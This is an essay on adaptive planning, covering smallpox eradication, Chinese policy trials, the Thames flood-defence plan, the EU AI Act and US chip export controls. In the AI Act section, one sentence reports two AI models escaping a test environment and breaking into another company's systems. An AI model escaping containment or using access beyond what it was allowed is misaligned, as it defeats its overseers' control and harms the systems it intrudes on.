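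The head of WHO expected the smallpox eradication campaign to fail and reportedly wanted an American to run it so that people would blame the Americans, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications on the campaign. The job went to Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist whom the Soviet Union also trusted. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, and during the campaign it and the United States gave most of the 407 million donated doses of vaccine. Both countries stood to gain from eradication. The United States, for example, was spending about $140 million a year on keeping smallpox out, while its programme in West and Central Africa was to cost $15 million in total.

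That African programme began as a plan to vaccinate children against measles. According to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter in the official history of the eradication, epidemiologists at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) thought the plan was unsound because African governments could not afford to keep buying the vaccine after the Americans left. The United States had already promised the help, so they proposed adding smallpox, which they hoped to get rid of for good.

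### Outbreaks in eastern Nigeria

In December 1966 a CDC team under William Foege was training staff in eastern Nigeria and waiting for its vehicles when a missionary reported smallpox in a village. The team borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended after 19 cases. Missionaries with radios helped the team find two more outbreaks, which it stopped within three weeks by vaccinating only the patients' households and other contacts in the village.

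The team then asked clinics and missions across the region for weekly reports and concentrated on the places with cases. By the end of June 1967, transmission seemed to have stopped, although the team had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people. Civil war interrupted the work almost immediately, but laboratories found no smallpox virus in the suspected cases that doctors later investigated there.

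In June 1968 Foege proposed that all programmes in the region put finding and containing outbreaks first. Teams would search hardest in September and October, when the disease was at its seasonal low and they would have the fewest outbreaks to stop. Every country adopted the plan except Nigeria, which, because of the war, gave priority to finishing its mass vaccination. In the first half of 1968, active searching found 5 per cent of the known cases in nine countries, but by October it was finding two-thirds. The region had its last known case in May 1970.

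Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, later described this as "converting from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment". But *Western and Central Africa* records that mass vaccination continued and even sped up, with 33 million people vaccinated in 1969, so the regional figures cannot show what containment alone would have achieved. Even the result in eastern Nigeria is less clear than it looks, because smallpox seems usually to have entered most of that region from the north rather than persisting there.

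Better evidence that mass vaccination was not enough comes from Central Java. A survey in 1969 found that more than 95 per cent of its 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the few people whom the vaccinators had missed. The original target had seemed reasonable. Suppose each patient would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, and immune people are evenly spread, each patient infects *R*(1 − *v*) others, and the disease dies out when

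*v* > 1 − 1/*R*.

Cohen gives a range of 3.5 to 6 for *R*, so the share of people who must be immune is between 71 and 83 per cent. But immune people were not evenly spread, because vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren and others who were easy to reach. This raised their totals while leaving large groups unprotected. Like Soviet factories, they met targets for activity in ways that undermined the purpose of the targets. Under containment, they vaccinated the people most likely to catch the disease next.

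### Why smallpox could be beaten

The American programme's results also depended heavily on the disease. The same teams vaccinated more than 28 million people against measles in the same countries, but measles came back. In crowded cities, a mass campaign cut cases by about half for a single year. Measles spread much faster than smallpox, and the vaccine worked only after a baby had lost its mother's antibodies. Health workers therefore had to reach each child within a few months, before the virus did, and running campaigns often enough was too expensive.

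The smallpox campaign had more room for error. One vaccination protected people for years, and the disease spread slowly enough for a team to arrive and vaccinate those around a patient. No animals carried the virus, so it died out in nature once people stopped passing it on.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to see. Even schoolchildren recognised the rash, and very few people were infected without symptoms. Survivors often had pockmarks, so surveyors could tell where smallpox had been common even if nobody had reported it. In northern Nigeria they found pockmarks on about a quarter of people, compared with 3 per cent in Togo. Successful vaccination also left a scar, which let inspectors check vaccinators' claims by looking at people's arms in a market.

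Good management still mattered. When WHO first tested the vaccines that countries were using, fewer than 10 per cent of samples were acceptable, but 96 per cent of batches met the standard by 1976. Henderson's staff in Geneva often ignored WHO's rules with good reason, since a request for vaccine from Uganda once took five months to reach them through the regional office. They also gave national teams considerable freedom to find methods that suited local conditions. Cohen warns that senior Americans and Europeans wrote most of the published accounts and may have given their own leadership too much credit.

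Some vaccinators used force. One epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh recalled chasing people who ran away and breaking down the doors of those who locked themselves in. Luck also helped, and Henderson thought the campaign might have failed if it had begun a year earlier or later. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

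Henderson said that eradication proved "infinitely more difficult than I or anyone else had imagined". The economist Albert Hirschman thought such ignorance could be useful. In 1967 he argued that people underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve problems. If they foresaw the difficulties they would never begin, but once committed they have to find solutions. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand". In one of his examples, a paper mill in East Pakistan lost its bamboo supply soon after it opened, and its managers found new suppliers and began looking for other plants to use. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) notes that Hirschman saw limits to the principle, since ingenuity cannot overcome some difficulties.

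Hirschman had studied only eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, argued that ignorance also has an "evil twin", which hides disappointing benefits as well as high costs. Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, then tested Hirschman's idea on a much larger set of projects. If ingenuity usually makes up for unexpected costs, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Flyvbjerg found that they did not, a result extremely unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). He concluded that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not start. The ENR's *Study*, a news report in an engineering magazine, describes later Oxford research on 2,062 public projects, which found that forecasters had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 per cent. At the low end of that range, a project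 forecast to return $1.50 for every dollar spent would only break even.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, replied that Flyvbjerg had attacked a straw man by counting only narrow costs and benefits. Ika examined 161 World Bank projects and found that the hiding hand was more common than its opposite. The two disagree partly about what success means, because a project can go far over budget and still produce something valuable. Ika's objection is reasonable, and the slow growth of Korean exports shows how an early count can miss benefits. But a test of whether ignorance helps would also have to include good projects that people never started because they saw the difficulties too clearly, and such projects rarely leave records.

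Flyvbjerg's argument is better advice for planners, because they cannot choose to be ignorant of only the problems they will be able to solve. The managers at Kongwa improvised when clearing the bush proved harder than expected, but the groundnut scheme still failed. Foege's team does fit Hirschman's description quite well, since it found a better method partly because its vehicles had not arrived. But the leaders of the smallpox campaign and the Korean drive had heard plenty of warnings and went ahead anyway.

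### What the failed plans lacked

The Korean planners and the smallpox campaign were both trying to repeat what others had already done. Japan had built up the same heavy industries a decade or so earlier, and many countries had eliminated smallpox within their borders. Neither example guaranteed success in a poorer country, but each showed that the basic method could work, which was evidence the planners at Kongwa did not have.

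Success in these two programmes was also hard to fake for long. Korean managers could not order foreigners to buy their goods. Some health workers hid smallpox cases for fear of punishment, but a hidden outbreak tended to spread, and somebody else would notice the new cases. By contrast, the acreage at Kongwa and the number of villagers in Tanzania could keep rising regardless of the harvest.

In the smallpox campaign, the goal stayed the same while field staff changed how they pursued it. Foege could report an awkward result from eastern Nigeria, and within about 18 months most of the region had adopted his approach. By contrast, Peng Dehuai lost his post for bringing Mao much more urgent news. Korea offers weaker evidence of this kind of correction. Park's government kept to the same six industries until his death, so export results probably did more to correct the firms than the planners.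 But private firms ran most of the factories, and their managers could decide how to build a ship or roll steel. Tanzanian farmers lost that kind of control when officials moved them off the land they knew.

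## Plans made to be revised: Chinese policy trials and London's flood defences

The smallpox campaign found a better method partly by luck, when a team in Nigeria had to improvise without its vehicles. A government can also arrange in advance to learn as it goes. After 1978, China's leaders tested most major reforms in a few places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. In London, the Environment Agency, England's public body for flood protection, has a plan for the Thames that runs to 2100 but does not yet settle what should replace the city's main flood barrier.

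### From a few villages to the whole country

Farmers started the best-known Chinese trial. In late 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided up the collective's fields. Each household would deliver its share of the village's quota to the state and keep whatever else it grew. Other villages in the province were making similar arrangements, and Wan Li, the provincial party leader, protected them even though national policy still forbade dividing the land. Beijing permitted household contracts in poor and remote areas in 1980 and endorsed them generally in 1982. By the end of 1983 nearly all of rural China was using them.

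The contracts gave farmers a much better reason to work than Soviet managers had under rising targets. Fixed quotas were also less dangerous than in 1959, because the state now took a smaller share of the harvest. Farmers could again decide what to plant and when. Anhui had tried a very similar system in 1961, after the famine, but Mao stopped it. Villagers knew both times that household farming worked, but their leaders let them prove it only after Mao's death.

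Central leaders had a larger part in creating the special economic zones. In 1980 they set up four on the south-east coast, the most famous in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. Foreign companies paid lower taxes there, and managers had much more freedom over hiring and prices. In 1984 the government gave some of the same freedoms to fourteen other coastal cities. If the zones had failed, state industry in the rest of the country would have carried on much as before.

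The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, called this way of making policy "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials could try things, but they needed central leaders to protect them from opponents and to decide which results to spread. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe how a typical trial came to proceed:

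1. A ministry publishes general guidelines, sometimes after a local government has already tried something similar.
2. The ministry assigns the trial to certain provinces or asks for volunteers, and the provinces usually choose the cities or counties.
3. Each local government writes its own plan for carrying out the trial.
4. If the results look good, the ministry adds more places and holds up some of the early ones as models.
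5. The central government either makes the policy national or quietly stops extending it.

Officials rarely cancel a failed trial openly. That makes failure less embarrassing, which probably encourages them to try more things, but other officials may never find out what went wrong.

Heilmann found that trials worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting private and foreign business. They largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required public pressure and strict enforcement from Beijing. *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, a study of state-owned companies from 1978 to 2008, makes a more modest case for trials in that sector. It finds that the trials were valuable mainly because they gave officials and managers practice with new methods and weakened old loyalties, which prepared the sector for larger reforms. The Asian financial crisis and the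 negotiations to join the World Trade Organization then triggered those reforms.

### Ang's directed improvisation

Yuen Yuen Ang, another political scientist, gives local officials a larger role in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016). She calls the Chinese approach "directed improvisation", which SMU's *Recap* of one of her lectures explains as direction from the top combined with improvisation from below. Central reformers set the goals and limits, and local officials worked out how to reach the goals with whatever they had.

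Ang argues that China built markets before it had good institutions, such as honest courts and professional regulators, whereas economists often advise poor countries to build the institutions first. According to VoegelinView's review of Ang's book, *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap*, officials first built markets with weak institutions, the growing markets then stimulated stronger institutions, and these in turn preserved the markets. For example, officials in a poor county with no investment office might look for investors among their relatives and former classmates. Once the county has many companies, it can afford a proper office, and the companies have reason to demand one.

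Ang asked local officials whether good government had produced growth in their area or growth had made better government possible. They found the question astonishingly naive, according to *The practitioner's view of economic development* (Batson, 2016). One answer was "We do what we must and then adjust as we go along". This resembles Lindblom's muddling through, but the steps added up to a far more radical change than Lindblom expected of the method.

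Ang's account is better evidence of how officials worked than of why China grew. The country also had cheap labour, high savings and rich neighbours with money to invest, and abandoning Mao's worst policies would by itself have raised output. One country's history cannot establish how much improvisation added to growth. But China's case does show that a strong central government can leave room for local knowledge, which Tanzania's government did not do when it moved farmers into villages.

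### Which places got the trials

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy experiments, run by 98 central ministries and commissions. The experiments lasted a little over two years on average. About 54 per cent of the policies became national.

To learn how a policy will work across a country, a government should try it in places that resemble the country. The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the trials, explicitly asks for sites that are "fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked whether they were by comparing income per head in participating and non-participating places in the year before each trial. In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the participating places were richer on average. In about half of the experiments, the gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

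Wang and Yang found slightly more bias towards rich places in simple trials than in complicated ones. A government might have good reason to start a complicated policy in a rich place, where a competent local administration will give it a fairer test, but that would not explain this pattern. The bias was also greater where Beijing had not yet settled on a national timetable, and so had more to learn.

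Their explanation is that the people choosing the sites had other aims. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were about 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, while a failed trial brought no such benefit. Ambitious leaders, who tended to govern richer places, therefore sought out trials. Ministries also assigned 29 per cent more trials to a province when one of its former officials became their minister. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to these incentives. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest, which may be politically sensible but leaves out areas where a policy is likely to meet resistance.

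A reform of county finances shows how the choice of trial sites can affect the results. From the early 2000s, the government let some counties deal directly with their province instead of going through the prefecture, the level in between, which gave them more control over money. The counties in the first two years were much richer than the rest, and later rounds moved to poorer ones. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties grow but left poorer ones worse off, and they estimate that the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out nationwide. Officials who looked only at the first rounds would have seen a success, but the government ran more than ten rounds, covering 1,246 counties, and never made the reform national. By contrast, it tried carbon trading in seven of the most developed cities and provinces from 2011 and took it national in 2021 after a single round.

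### Extra effort and smaller effects

Local leaders who wanted a trial to succeed could also spend more on it. Wang and Yang matched each experiment to a category of county spending and found that taking part raised spending in that category by about 5 per cent. The increase was larger where leaders had more hope of promotion. When a policy became national, counties that had not taken part in the trial did not raise their spending in the same way. This is subtler than the false reports of Soviet managers, since the results were real, but few other places would make the same effort.

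A careful government could allow for this, so Wang and Yang tested whether Beijing did by studying lucky events that had nothing to do with whether a policy worked. Counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on how steep the land is and on national interest rates. When these factors doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader during a trial had a similar effect when the new leader had more to gain from promotion. Neither should have affected Beijing's decisions if it had worked out why the trials went well.

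Once policies went national, their effects on local growth were on average 74 per cent smaller than in the trials. A reform that appeared to add 1 percentage point to growth in a trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Counties that resembled the trial sites gained more than others, so policies chosen through trials may also have widened the gap between rich and poor regions.

Some of this shrinkage would occur even in unbiased trials, because a government that extends the policies with the best results will pick some that did well by chance. Growth is also a poor measure of policies with other purposes, such as crop insurance. Wang and Yang note that they did not study whether China would have done better without trials, and nothing in their figures suggests that it would have. Beijing chose not to extend almost half of the policies it tried. Trials that exaggerate one policy's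 benefits fourfold can still show that another policy is disastrous. The Millennium Villages project had similar weaknesses, because it chose sites with supportive leaders and gave them budgets that local governments could not sustain. Both designs could have been improved fairly simply by choosing sites at random and limiting their spending to what other places would later have.

### Tighter control from Beijing

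Wang and Yang counted 76 new experiments in 2013, the most in any year, but the annual number had fallen by nearly half by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found a broader shift away from local initiative. About 80 per cent of new policy ideas had started locally, but after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Before 2013, officials who innovated more had better chances of promotion. Afterwards this advantage vanished, and those who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly did better.

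Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies handed down from Beijing were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to a region's industries and private investment, citing wind farms in provinces with little wind. They estimate that the economic costs of centralising were more than four times the benefits. Under the old system, though, policies seem to have spread partly because somebody was promoting them and not only because they worked. When the official who had devised a policy moved on, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 per cent.

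*Institutionalized trial and error*, a study of China's rural reform zones, disputes the idea that experimentation has withered. It counts 226 projects in these zones between 2010 and 2019, of which 144 influenced legislation. Both findings can be true if formal trials continue on subjects Beijing chooses while fewer ideas come from below. But a government that mostly tests its own ideas is less likely to come across something like household farming, which it had banned.

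### A plan for the Thames to 2100

London cannot test a flood barrier in one borough the way a county can test a new tax rule, so it needs an adaptive plan, in which planners decide in advance what they will watch and which observations will change the plan's course. *A practical guide to long-term planning* (weeatquince, 2021) describes such plans as "not very common". Its author, who had spent two years advising government officials, mostly in Britain, found that long-term plans are nearly always made another way. Officials agree on a broad vision, set a few targets 10 to 30 years ahead, and then write more detailed plans for the next few years. Hardly any organisation sets targets more than about 30 years ahead. These claims rest on an experienced practitioner's impressions and a popular book on long-term thinking, not on a systematic count.

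The guide uses the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which looks much further ahead than 30 years, as an example of adaptive planning. In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed more than 300 people in England. The government later built the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river east of central London, but it did not begin operating until 1982. The Environment Agency published the plan in 2012 to prepare for higher seas. By the agency's 2023 figures, the plan covers more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property.

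The planners did not know how far the sea would rise, so they worked out several ways to protect the city. London could raise its river walls and improve the existing barrier, set aside low-lying land to hold flood water, or build a new barrier or a permanent dam with locks further downstream. Most of these options begin with the same work, such as maintaining the present walls and keeping land free beside the river, so the agency could start without choosing between them. Rushing into a large new barrier would have wasted money if the sea rose slowly, while ruling one out could have left the city exposed if it rose fast.

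The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) describes ten indicators that help the agency decide when to raise the defences or build a new barrier, and detect changes in the estuary that the planners did not foresee. They include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and buildings on the floodplain. The agency checks them every five years and updates the whole plan at least every ten. A flood does more damage where more people live, and Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the population of the plan's area grew by 14 per cent between 2012 and 2022.

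### When a decision is due

An indicator helps only if somebody knows which measured level should lead to action. This level, called a trigger, starts a decision agreed beforehand. It has to come well before the danger point to allow for the lead time, which is the time between a decision and a working defence.

Suppose the existing defences are adequate until the sea has risen by a threshold *H*. The sea is rising at a rate *r*, and a new barrier takes *L* years to design, approve and build. If the government decides when the sea has risen by *x*, the rise will have reached *x* + *rL* by the time the barrier works. For the barrier to be ready in time, this must be no more than *H*, so the decision is due when

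*x* = *H* − *rL*.

With a threshold of 50 cm and a lead time of 30 years, the results are:

| Rise per year | Rise during the lead time | Decide when the sea has risen by | Years until the decision, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 15 cm | 35 cm | 70 |
| 1 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 20 |
| 2 cm | 60 cm | too late from the start | none |

Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 cm a year halves the time until the sea reaches the threshold, from 100 years to 50. But it cuts the time left to decide from 70 years to 20, because the barrier still takes 30 years to build. At 2 cm a year, the sea reaches the threshold after 25 years, so the barrier would be finished too late even if work began immediately.

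The slower rates in the table are realistic. According to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, or roughly half a centimetre a year over a century. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise of up to 1.15 metres under a higher scenario, or a little over one centimetre a year.

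If a government fixed its trigger at 35 cm and never revised it, and the sea turned out to be rising by 1 cm a year, the barrier would be ready only at 65 cm and London would have spent 15 years with inadequate defences. The rate in the formula also has to be the average over the coming 30 years, which nobody can measure yet. If the sea is rising by 0.5 cm a year now but will be rising by 1 cm a year in 30 years, the average is about 0.75 cm and the decision is due at 27.5 cm rather than 35 cm. The trigger therefore still depends on a forecast, and forecasts are harder to make for anything that is speeding up, as AI is.

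Infrequent reviews also reduce the warning time. At 1 cm a year, the sea can rise 5 cm between one five-year review and the next, so a cautious agency would decide at any review that found a rise of 15 cm or more. But if the agency secured the land and finished the designs early, cutting the lead time to 20 years, it could wait until the rise reached 30 cm and have another ten years of measurements before committing itself. Climate London lists securing land for future defences among the tasks for 2023 to 2035.

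### What the review brought forward

The agency published its first full monitoring review in 2021 and an updated plan in May 2023. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, two of the main dates moved:

| | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or improve the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |

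Frequent closures can push the Thames Barrier to its limit well before the water is high enough to come over the top. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing the barrier too often makes it less reliable, because engineers have less time to maintain it. Doing so also harms water quality and disrupts shipping. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close for more ordinary high tides, and by 2021 it was approaching its 200th closure. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open during more of these tides.

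The agency also corrected its estimate of how much mudflat and marsh rising water would destroy along the estuary by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598. It kept open all the options for replacing the barrier. The agency changed its dates because of what it had measured and learned, before a flood forced it to, which is roughly how an adaptive plan should work. This does not yet show that the plan will succeed, because bringing a deadline forward is much easier than building walls by 2050.

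The dates may already need to change again. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that London will need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned because of climate change. If "planned" refers to the 2023 timetable and the lead time is unchanged, the decision set for 2040 was due in about 2020. The agency would then have to build faster or accept more risk for a while.

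### What trials and triggers need

Policy trials and triggers for revising a plan both depend on a signal that is measurable and hard to distort. Sea level is nearly ideal because officials can't alter it to win promotion. Economic growth in a Chinese county was also measurable, but local leaders could push it up for the length of a trial.

The signal also has to arrive early enough to act on. Chinese officials measured the 1959 harvest so slowly that even a well-chosen trigger would not have helped. Similarly, a two-year trial can end before slow harm from a policy shows, such as worn-out soil.

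Both methods assume that mistakes will be survivable. A bad trial hurts one county, and the government can end it. A flood in central London would be much worse, so the Thames planners have to leave a wide margin and risk building too early. No margin would cover the worst case in the study that Xinhua reports, in which unstable ice sheets raise the sea around Britain by more than 15 metres by 2300. That would put much of London under water whatever the height of its river walls.

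Finally, someone must be obliged to act on a plan's reviews. The ministers behind the groundnut scheme promised to keep reviewing it but never said which result would make them stop. The Thames plan has dates and indicators, but according to the University of Southampton, the Environment Agency is responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 defences, and other organisations and landowners must look after the rest. According to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisers wrote to the environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, about the ten-year review. They asked the government to give the plan legal force in land-use decisions, find a long-term source of money, and review how other owners maintain and pay for their defences. Without such powers, the agency can measure sea level accurately and announce that a decision is due, but it still has to persuade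 others to pay for the defences.

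## The EU AI Act and US chip export controls

Unlike the Thames planners, who have to deal with a rising sea, governments that try to steer AI face companies that redesign products to fit the rules, rival states with their own ambitions, and a technology that can change a great deal before a law has passed. The European Union wrote one large law, the AI Act, and the United States restricted exports of the specialised chips that supply most of the world's compute, the processing power used to train or run AI.

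### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by the harm they could do in their intended use. *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the categories as unacceptable, high and limited risk. Public authorities could not use AI to score citizens' general behaviour. A company selling software to rank job applicants would have to test it and keep records, while the maker of a simple chatbot would only have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

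The draft assumed that the maker of an AI system knew what it was for. This was reasonable in 2021, when most commercial AI did one job. But the language model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a poem, fix a program or rank job applicants, depending on what the user asked. OpenAI had no single intended use to assess, and companies that built products on the model could not see how OpenAI had trained it. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models before the EU published the final Act in July 2024.

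So the draft's premise became outdated, but lawmakers had time to correct it before passing the Act, partly because the EU takes so long to legislate. If they had passed the Act in early 2022, they would have needed a second law to fix it.

The added chapter sets two tiers of duties. Makers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

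### The digital omnibus

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of it in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, and a version of this became law in July 2026. The main dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First banned practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
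| Power to fine those makers | August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | none | December 2026 |

Missing technical standards were a major cause of the delays. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets an official European standard, so the standards would give companies practical instructions for obeying the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The plan failed for a very common reason, a timetable that the standards bodies could not meet, rather than because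 a premise had gone out of date.

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules apply a fixed number of months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. The Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger and kept only the final dates. This gave companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice between enforcing rules that nobody has fully explained and passing another delay.

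Negotiators nearly ran out of time. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they had expected to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing about products that other EU safety laws cover. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared for August on schedule may be less likely to prepare on time for the next deadline. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had delayed the deadline without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems.

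In December 2026 the EU is therefore enforcing the chapter that lawmakers added late, while most of the high-risk rules from the original draft do not yet apply. Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

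National governments are further behind. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their main enforcement contact was. Gao also describes an accident in July 2026, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

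### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission can revise some parts of the Act through "delegated acts", which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can use them to raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold, add other measures of ability, and change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can also put a particular model below the threshold in the upper tier, based on factors such as its test results or number of business users. A company above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong there. Most of the practical detail for general-purpose models is in a code of practice, which is even easier to revise.

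The application dates, the banned practices and the division between uses and models are in the body of the law, so changing them takes the full legislative procedure. For the omnibus, that took roughly eight months, even with a deadline approaching. Other parts of the Act are adaptive but lack a proper trigger. The Commission has to update the threshold "when necessary", but no measured value determines when that is.

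### What training compute misses

Training compute appealed to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before they release a model. In 2023 it was also a fairly good guide to ability, since companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. If a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above.

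Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having models reason at length before they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many for one of 100,000. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, but neither adds to the model's total training compute. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, uses evidence of such gains to argue that rules based only on training scale are likely to be incomplete.

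Distillation is a further problem. A developer trains a "student" model on answers or demonstrations produced by a strong "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on them. Writing the solutions takes 2 × 10²² operations and the extra training takes 6 × 10²¹. Under the Act's preamble, both count towards the student's total, but together they come to about a quarter of 1 per cent of the threshold. The student may pick up skills that the teacher gained from a training run far above the threshold.

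The premise is weaker than it was, but not false. The most capable models still need enormous training runs, so they exceed the threshold. A smaller model that is very good at one dangerous task is more likely to fall below it. The Commission could place such a model in the upper tier by decision, but only if its staff noticed it.

### Chips made to fit the rules

American policy also relies on compute, but it restricts the hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest revision, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and use frontier AI. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from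 early 2025, adds a second aim, crippling China's ability to make substitutes.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, an American company and the leading maker of AI chips, was among the first to adapt. It slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. BIS banned the H800 a year later and based the new limits on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but slightly faster memory.

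The H20 became more useful than its processing power suggested when developers began to rely on long reasoning, because the speed of a chip's memory largely determines how fast it can produce tokens. Nvidia had met the export limits without serving their purpose, much as Soviet factories met their targets by making steel too thick. The limits also treated processing power for training as the main thing to deny China, a premise that was becoming outdated.

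BIS did not tighten the rules steadily after that. It introduced three large restrictions in 2025 and later withdrew or suspended each of them. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives the latest dates for one:

| Restriction | Introduced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, which set up licensing for AI chips worldwide | January 2025 | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
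| Licences for selling the H20 to China | April 2025 | The administration said in July 2025 that it would grant them |
| Affiliates Rule, which extended limits on blacklisted companies to their affiliates | September 2025 | BIS suspended it in November 2025, now until January 2027 |

American companies and allied governments had protested against the Diffusion Rule before its reversal, and the other two reversals came during trade negotiations with China. None of the three was based on a measurement of what the restriction had achieved, so frequent revision did not make the controls an adaptive plan. Responding to lobbying and diplomacy may have been sensible, but officials learned little from it about whether the controls worked.

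### Efficiency, home-made chips and rented ones

Chinese developers got more out of the chips they had. In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at roughly 4 per cent of the price. Rhodium Group disagreed with the many people who took this as a sign that the controls had failed. American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them to far more chips, and DeepSeek said that a shortage of chips was seriously holding it back.

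China also made more of its own chips. The controls had cut it off from the extreme-ultraviolet machines that other manufacturers use for the most advanced designs. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, instead made AI chips for Huawei on older machines, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that the share of chips that were usable rose from 20 to 40 per cent in about a year. SMIC still had help from abroad, because the Dutch and Japanese governments had not stopped their companies from servicing equipment already in Chinese factories. Huawei's chips also needed high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. BIS restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile.

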